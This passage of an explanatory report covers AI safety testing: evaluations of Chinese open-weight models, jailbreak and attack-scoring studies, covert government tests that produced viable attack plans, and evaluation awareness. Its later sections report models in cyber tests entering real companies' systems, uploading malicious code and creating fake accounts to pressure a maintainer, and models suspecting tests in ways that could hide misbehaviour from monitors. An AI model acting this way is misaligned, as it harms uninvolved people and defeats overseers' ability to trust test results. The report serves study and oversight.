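CAISI acknowledges that testing Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own services might have produced different results. This objection is weaker for jailbreaks, because in the FAR.AI experiment Struppek and colleagues attacked DeepSeek's official service, with whatever filters it had, and their attacks nearly always worked.

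Anyone who has the weights can also remove the refusals, for example through abliteration, which alters the model's parameters so that it no longer declines requests. CAISI did not test altered models, and it regards its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easy misuse is. A criminal can alter a private copy this way but cannot alter a company's copy from outside. GLM-5.2's refusals therefore do little to stop a determined criminal with suitable hardware, but its resistance to planted instructions can still protect a business that uses it.

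### The politics of the evaluations

CAISI's work on Chinese models has a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the centre to evaluate them. NIST announced the DeepSeek results with a statement from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name, lists among the centre's tasks evaluating "adversary" systems and working to ensure US dominance of international standards.

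Lutnick's conclusion goes far beyond the evidence. CAISI had tested three models from one company, and those results cannot show that foreign AI in general is dangerous. GLM-5.2 is also foreign, and none of the public hijacking attacks worked on it.

The measurements are more trustworthy than the statement. CAISI has published results that favour Chinese developers, including GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking and the lower cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro on most benchmarks. It also committed to its V4 Pro benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did worst. The Cisco and FAR.AI tests support CAISI's finding that jailbreaks work easily on DeepSeek's models. Neither covered hijacking, so they do not confirm the 12-fold difference.

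CAISI keeps some of its benchmarks private, including the hijacking test it used on GLM-5.2, so developers can't train their models on the test. Outsiders can't repeat it exactly either, but they can download the same models and try their own attacks.

### The case for open weights

That freedom to test is one of the best arguments for open weights. Some developers of closed models forbid outside testing, but CAISI could download GLM-5.2 from a public website and test it on its own servers. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute examined Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights, they could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

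Outsiders can also try to repair an open-weight model. Ticong reports that Huawei worked with Zhejiang University on a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe. Huawei says it blocks nearly all common threats, but deployers would need to test that claim, and it doesn't protect people who keep using the original. Although outsiders are allowed to test an open-weight model, a business may adopt it before anyone does.

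Open weights help defenders as well as attackers. Z.ai published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects when it launched GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A company that cannot send its code to an outside service could run an open-weight model on its own machines to look for flaws in the code.

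Z.ai also took more care with this release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which works on AI governance, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay.

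The delay did not produce reliable safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and so has a commercial interest in the comparison, but GLM-5.3's weights are public, so outsiders can check the result for that model. The security company Irregular also tested GLM-5.3, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. Irregular had not seen a stronger result from an openly available model.

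Another advantage of running a downloaded model is that it stays the same until the business replaces it. OpenAI, by contrast, changed GPT-4o in April 2025 without advance notice. The business's test results for a downloaded model remain valid as long as the rest of the product does not change, but any faults the tests missed also remain.

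## How much organisations test, and what outside testers still find

Most organisations now report that they check the security of AI tools before using them. Outside testers still find serious faults in the most popular chatbots, even though their developers also test them. Both kinds of evidence can mislead, because a company can report a testing process that covers very little, and a tester's headline percentage can depend on how the tester scored the replies.

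### What organisations report

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 804 leaders in 92 countries. The share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. In 2026, 40% of all organisations reviewed their tools periodically, 24% checked them only once, and about a third had no process.

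The rise is too large to be sampling error, since a random sample of 804 respondents would have a margin of error of only about 3 percentage points. A bigger worry is that leaders who fill in a long survey on cybersecurity may work for organisations that take it more seriously than most, and may not know in detail what their technical staff tested.

A process for assessing security also leaves out most of the failures described in this report. A company could check an AI tool for data leaks without checking whether it gives false legal advice or flatters its users. Even for security, a "yes" doesn't show how many tests the company ran, whether it tested the finished product, or whether a bad result could stop the launch. New York City's technology office could truthfully have answered "yes" based on the red-team test it summarised for the auditors in one page.

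A single test also goes out of date. A company that tested ChatGPT only in March 2025 would have had no results for the flattering version released in April.

A lack of skills may hold back testing more than a lack of awareness. In the same survey, 87% of respondents identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025, and data leaks were the leading concern about generative AI. When the World Economic Forum asked what made it hard to use AI for cybersecurity, 54% cited insufficient knowledge or skills. An organisation that lacks people to run an AI security tool will probably also struggle to find people who can test a chatbot by attacking it.

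Audits are better evidence than surveys because auditors check the answers. VA OIG (2026), a review by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, looked at the AI chat tools that the department offers its staff. Clinicians used these tools, which were not designed specifically for clinical use. The department gave clinicians general training and resources but did not centrally evaluate their prompts or the output that might influence decisions about patients.

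Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reports that clinicians used VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat for patient documentation. The inspector general concluded that the lack of oversight created risks for patients and made errors harder to monitor. Without central evaluation, the department could not easily know how often the tools were wrong.

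### Simulated teenagers planning violence

In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate published a test they ran on ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and played out 18 scenarios, including school shootings, religious bombings and assassinations.

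According to peq42's blog post on the study, *AI chatbots help teen users plan shootings in new investigation*, each scenario had four questions, and the last two sought information the user could act on. Clues earlier in the conversation pointed to distress or hatred, so a careful reader would have been alarmed before the last two questions. A chatbot that judges each message separately could miss these clues, and testing it only with single questions might not reveal the problem.

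The researchers sorted the replies into three groups, according to Voronoi (2026), a data-graphics site. The published results include how often each chatbot helped, refused or discouraged the user. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and only Claude consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76% of responses. Claude did not necessarily help in the other 24%, because a chatbot can refuse without trying to change the user's mind.

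One reply from DeepSeek wished the would-be attacker a "Happy (and safe) shooting!", according to the group's summary, which beSpacific's *Killer Apps* reproduces. But Gizmodo found the study's insights limited in "scope and statistical rigor". The study covered 720 responses, or 72 per chatbot, and Perplexity and Meta AI differed by only two replies, which is too small a gap to rank one below the other.

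The 72 replies were also not independent, because several came from the same scenario. If each of the 18 scenarios counts as one independent trial, a chatbot that helps in all of them could still have a true rate h as low as

h¹⁸ = 0.05, which gives h ≈ 0.85

Perplexity's 100% is therefore compatible with a rate of about 85% in similar scenarios, which would still be high. The wide gap between chatbots that nearly always helped and those that mostly refused is a more reliable finding, and it suggests that developers could have prevented much of the help. Most of the companies have since released newer models, so the percentages describe the products of late 2025.

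The group's summary also mentions a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. OpenAI's staff had flagged the suspect's use of ChatGPT as potentially linked to violence, and the company banned the account but did not alert the police. To find this kind of weakness, a company would have to test what its staff do after a safeguard has worked, because testing the model's replies cannot reveal it.

More recent tests of products for young people have also had poor results. In November 2026, a month after Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens poorly, another group judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children harmful. The figure rose to 82% when the testers used simple ways around the safeguards. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) calls the group the Center for Countering Digital Harm, apparently a mistaken name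 for the organisation that worked with CNN.

OpenAI had promised to notify parents when a child seemed to be in crisis, but the testers found that ChatGPT almost never did so. Testing a product against its developer's own promise is useful because it leaves less room to argue about the standard. It can also create legal risk. Oregon sued OpenAI in November 2026 for allegedly endangering children and misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety, and the group says its earlier research is helping the state's case.

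### The US government's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, tested four chatbots without telling their developers. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released to the public on 18 November, covers Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, the most used platforms in April 2026. GAO randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. The published results identify the chatbots only by letter, so readers cannot tell which one produced which plan.

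| | Platform A | Platform B | Platform C | Platform D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Bombing | Bombing | Electrical grid | Electrical grid |
| Gave usable information for an attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suggested a specific target | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suggested timing | Date and time | Date and time | No | Season |
| Refused, removed information or suspended the account at some point | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
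| Tester got past the safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each platform produced its plan in less than 12 hours. The auditors checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). These checks make the plans much stronger evidence of danger than a count of replies that merely sound alarming.

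GAO ran the experiment only once on each platform. If all four were equally likely to fail, with probability s, four failures in four attempts would give

s⁴ = 0.05, so s ≈ 0.47

The result therefore rules out, at the 95% confidence level, that such attempts fail more than about half the time. It cannot show that they always succeed or which chatbot is safest. Anthropic objected to GAO's comparison between the models, and a comparison would be weak with only one attempt per model and two different tasks.

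How bad the result looks also depends on whether one counts individual prompts or the whole attempt. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and divided the outcomes roughly into thirds: harmless answers, refusals, and replies that steered the user towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology audits, said the company was almost showing off its safeguards, but the auditors still got the information they wanted. If, for example, six of 300 replies contained the parts of a plan, the attack success rate would be only 2% per prompt, but the attempt as a whole would have succeeded, which matters more to a patient attacker.

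GAO's summary page, *Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the information was not new, but that the chatbots assembled it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. To measure the time saved precisely, testers would need to give the same task to people who had only a search engine. Even without that comparison, the speed is worrying, because someone who lacks the skill or patience to assemble a plan might otherwise give up.

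All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the tests. Anthropic also said it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any single one can fail. That is sensible, but the layers the auditors encountered in this test did not stop them. The companies may have fixed these weaknesses, though only a new test could confirm that.

### What counts as a successful attack

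A red team has to decide which replies count as harmful before it can report an attack success rate. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or relied on the criteria built into the software that scored the replies.

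Such software can work in very different ways. The simplest kind looks for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every other response as a successful attack. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for fake news wrote an obvious joke about a Tesla that runs on pizza and noted that the story was false. The simple method counts this as a success, but a person might reasonably decide that the joke could not mislead anyone.

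To measure how much the choice of evaluator matters, the researchers used a published attack to put 520 harmful requests to each of two older open-weight models. One researcher labelled all 1,040 replies by hand, and the same replies went to eight automated evaluators. The measured attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator, and two evaluators reversed the order of the models.

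| Who scored the replies | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Which model looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with written criteria | 4.2% | 5.0% | Little difference |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | Llama-3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | Llama-2 |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 harmful Llama-3 replies that the person had found, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that the person considered harmless. Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons, and the software had apparently flagged them because of their subject.

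Errors like these can cancel out and leave a plausible total. The person found 48 harmful replies in all. OpenAI Moderation missed 35 of them but wrongly flagged 45 others, so it reported

48 − 35 + 45 = 58

harmful replies, or 5.6% of the 1,040, compared with the person's 4.6%. A tester who compared only the two rates would think the software was nearly right, although about three quarters of the replies it flagged were harmless. Anyone who uses automated scoring should therefore check a sample of individual replies.

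Changing the threshold can also change the result. One evaluator rated each reply from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, but counting only the top score gave 1.3%. A company could cut its published failure rate by more than two thirds by raising the threshold, without improving its product.

The eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, and all ranked a second, much stronger attack far above the first. Automated scoring can therefore usually detect a large difference between attacks, but it is less reliable for the small differences that decide which of two similar models looks safer. The human labels also came from only one person, and another annotator might have judged some replies differently. Wan and colleagues recommend that testers publish their definition of harm and their threshold, and report results from more than one evaluator when they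 compare models.

### How instructions shape what testers find

The instructions given to testers can also change the results. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Some gave testers little more than an instruction to make the AI behave badly, while others gave them several hundred words of instructions that listed every category of harm. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two exercises that nominally tested the same product for the same harm could therefore have had very little in common.

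The researchers then simulated exercises in which a language model acted as the red team. They started with five sets of instructions from real exercises run by organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. They rewrote each set for three types of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The simulated red team wrote 100 attacks for each version and used them against five open-weight models, for 22,500 attacks in total. The attacker and the method of attack stayed the same throughout.

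Instructions that named a risk very broadly or very precisely led to more successful attacks than those in between. Short and long instructions also did better than medium-length ones. Success rates were higher when the instructions gave examples and lower when they defined the harm, but testers need a definition to score the replies consistently. One option would be to give the definition to the people who score the replies and let the attackers work more freely, though the experiment did not test this.

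The evidence is stronger for the effect of detail, which the researchers varied deliberately, than for the effects of length, examples and definitions, which depended largely on which of the five originals the text came from. Those originals also differed in other ways, so the cause is hard to isolate. People may also respond to instructions differently from a language model, although Feffer and colleagues found the same patterns when they used a more advanced model as both attacker and target.

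A company that hires a red team can use its instructions to the team to get more from the exercise at little extra cost. The published results should also include those instructions, so readers can see what the team was not asked to look for.

### Models that suspect a test

A test with good scoring and instructions can still mislead if the model recognises the test and changes its behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests some new models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

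A model can mention a possible test and then do exactly what it would have done anyway, so the 96% is not a measure of cheating. The danger is easiest to see with invented numbers. Let a be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it suspects a test, and b the rate when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, testers will measure

0.96a + 0.04b

If a is 1% and b is 10%, the measured rate is about 1.4%. The rate could be close to 10% in real use, where the model might rarely suspect a test.

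Testers can compare the runs in which the model mentioned a test with those in which it didn't, but only about 20 of 500 runs would fall in the second group. Even if the model behaved well in all 20, its failure rate could still be as high as about 15% under the 3/n bound. Those 20 runs may also involve unusual tasks, and the model may have suspected a test without saying so.

Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and its written reasoning about its plans. AISI reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. If models reveal less in their reasoning, testers will find it harder to tell whether a model is behaving well only because it is being watched.

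Tests that use real documents and ordinary tasks should help because they are more realistic. Developers can also examine how a model behaves in actual use, with suitable privacy protection for users. A model's ability to detect tests matters less for simple faults. For example, nothing suggests that New York's chatbot gave wrong answers about housing vouchers because it did not detect that it was being tested.

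### Tests that reached real companies

In the summer of 2026, it became clear that realistic tests can themselves be dangerous. Developers test whether models can break into computer systems because criminals might use them to do so. During such tests, models from three companies entered real systems.

Anthropic disclosed four cybersecurity incidents between 30 July and 9 September. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide their actions, but judged the behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their environment was real.

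CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) describe similar incidents at the other two developers, Meta and Google. None of the companies whose systems the models entered had agreed to take part in a test.

Anthropic's incidents show that a model that mistakes real use for a test may treat a real company as part of a game. The usual worry about test awareness is that a model will behave better when it detects a test than it would in real use.

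The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to take sustained action against real people, well beyond their task, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI's later investigation reports that Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reports that no harm resulted.

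When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. A mistaken belief about the setting therefore does not fully explain this behaviour, and clearer instructions alone would have been a poor safeguard.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access, began to monitor evaluations as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, though it acknowledges that it has more to do.

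Cutting off the internet would be safer still, but it would make a test less like a real attack and perhaps easier for a model to recognise. Testers can keep some realism by using private copies of websites and software that respond like the real ones. If they need a live connection, they can restrict it to listed addresses and have someone ready to stop the run. A deployer testing an email agent faces the same problem on a smaller scale, because an agent connected to the real mail system could send test messages to customers.

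### Who tests before release

Developers still do most of the testing before a model reaches the public, and they decide what to publish. Governments have begun testing models too. In the US, NIST announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave the government access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026, the government reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work, sometimes with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

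Early access lets a developer repair a fault before anyone exploits it. GAO's tests came after release, so any member of the public could have obtained similar plans in the meantime. But because the tests were covert, the auditors used the same products as everyone else and the companies had no chance to prepare, advantages that tests by agreement may lack. Governments would learn more by testing a model early with the developer's help and then testing the finished product without notice than by doing either alone.

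An agreement to share a model with a government also doesn't by itself give that government the power to stop its release. A developer can still launch a model after being warned about it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Government testers concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, which leaves charities, journalists and researchers to test for other harms. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the 2019 terrorist attack on Muslim worshippers in New Zealand, has tested 11 chatbots for the risk of drawing users into violent extremism. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes the foundation's Elevate benchmark, which tests how chatbots respond when someone brings them a grievance. Such groups usually get access to a product at the same time as the public, so their results come too late for its first users.

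Hardly any of this outside testing covers the products that deployers build. A bank that buys a model for its customer chatbot can ask the developer which tests covered that exact version, but it has to do its own testing of the finished chatbot.
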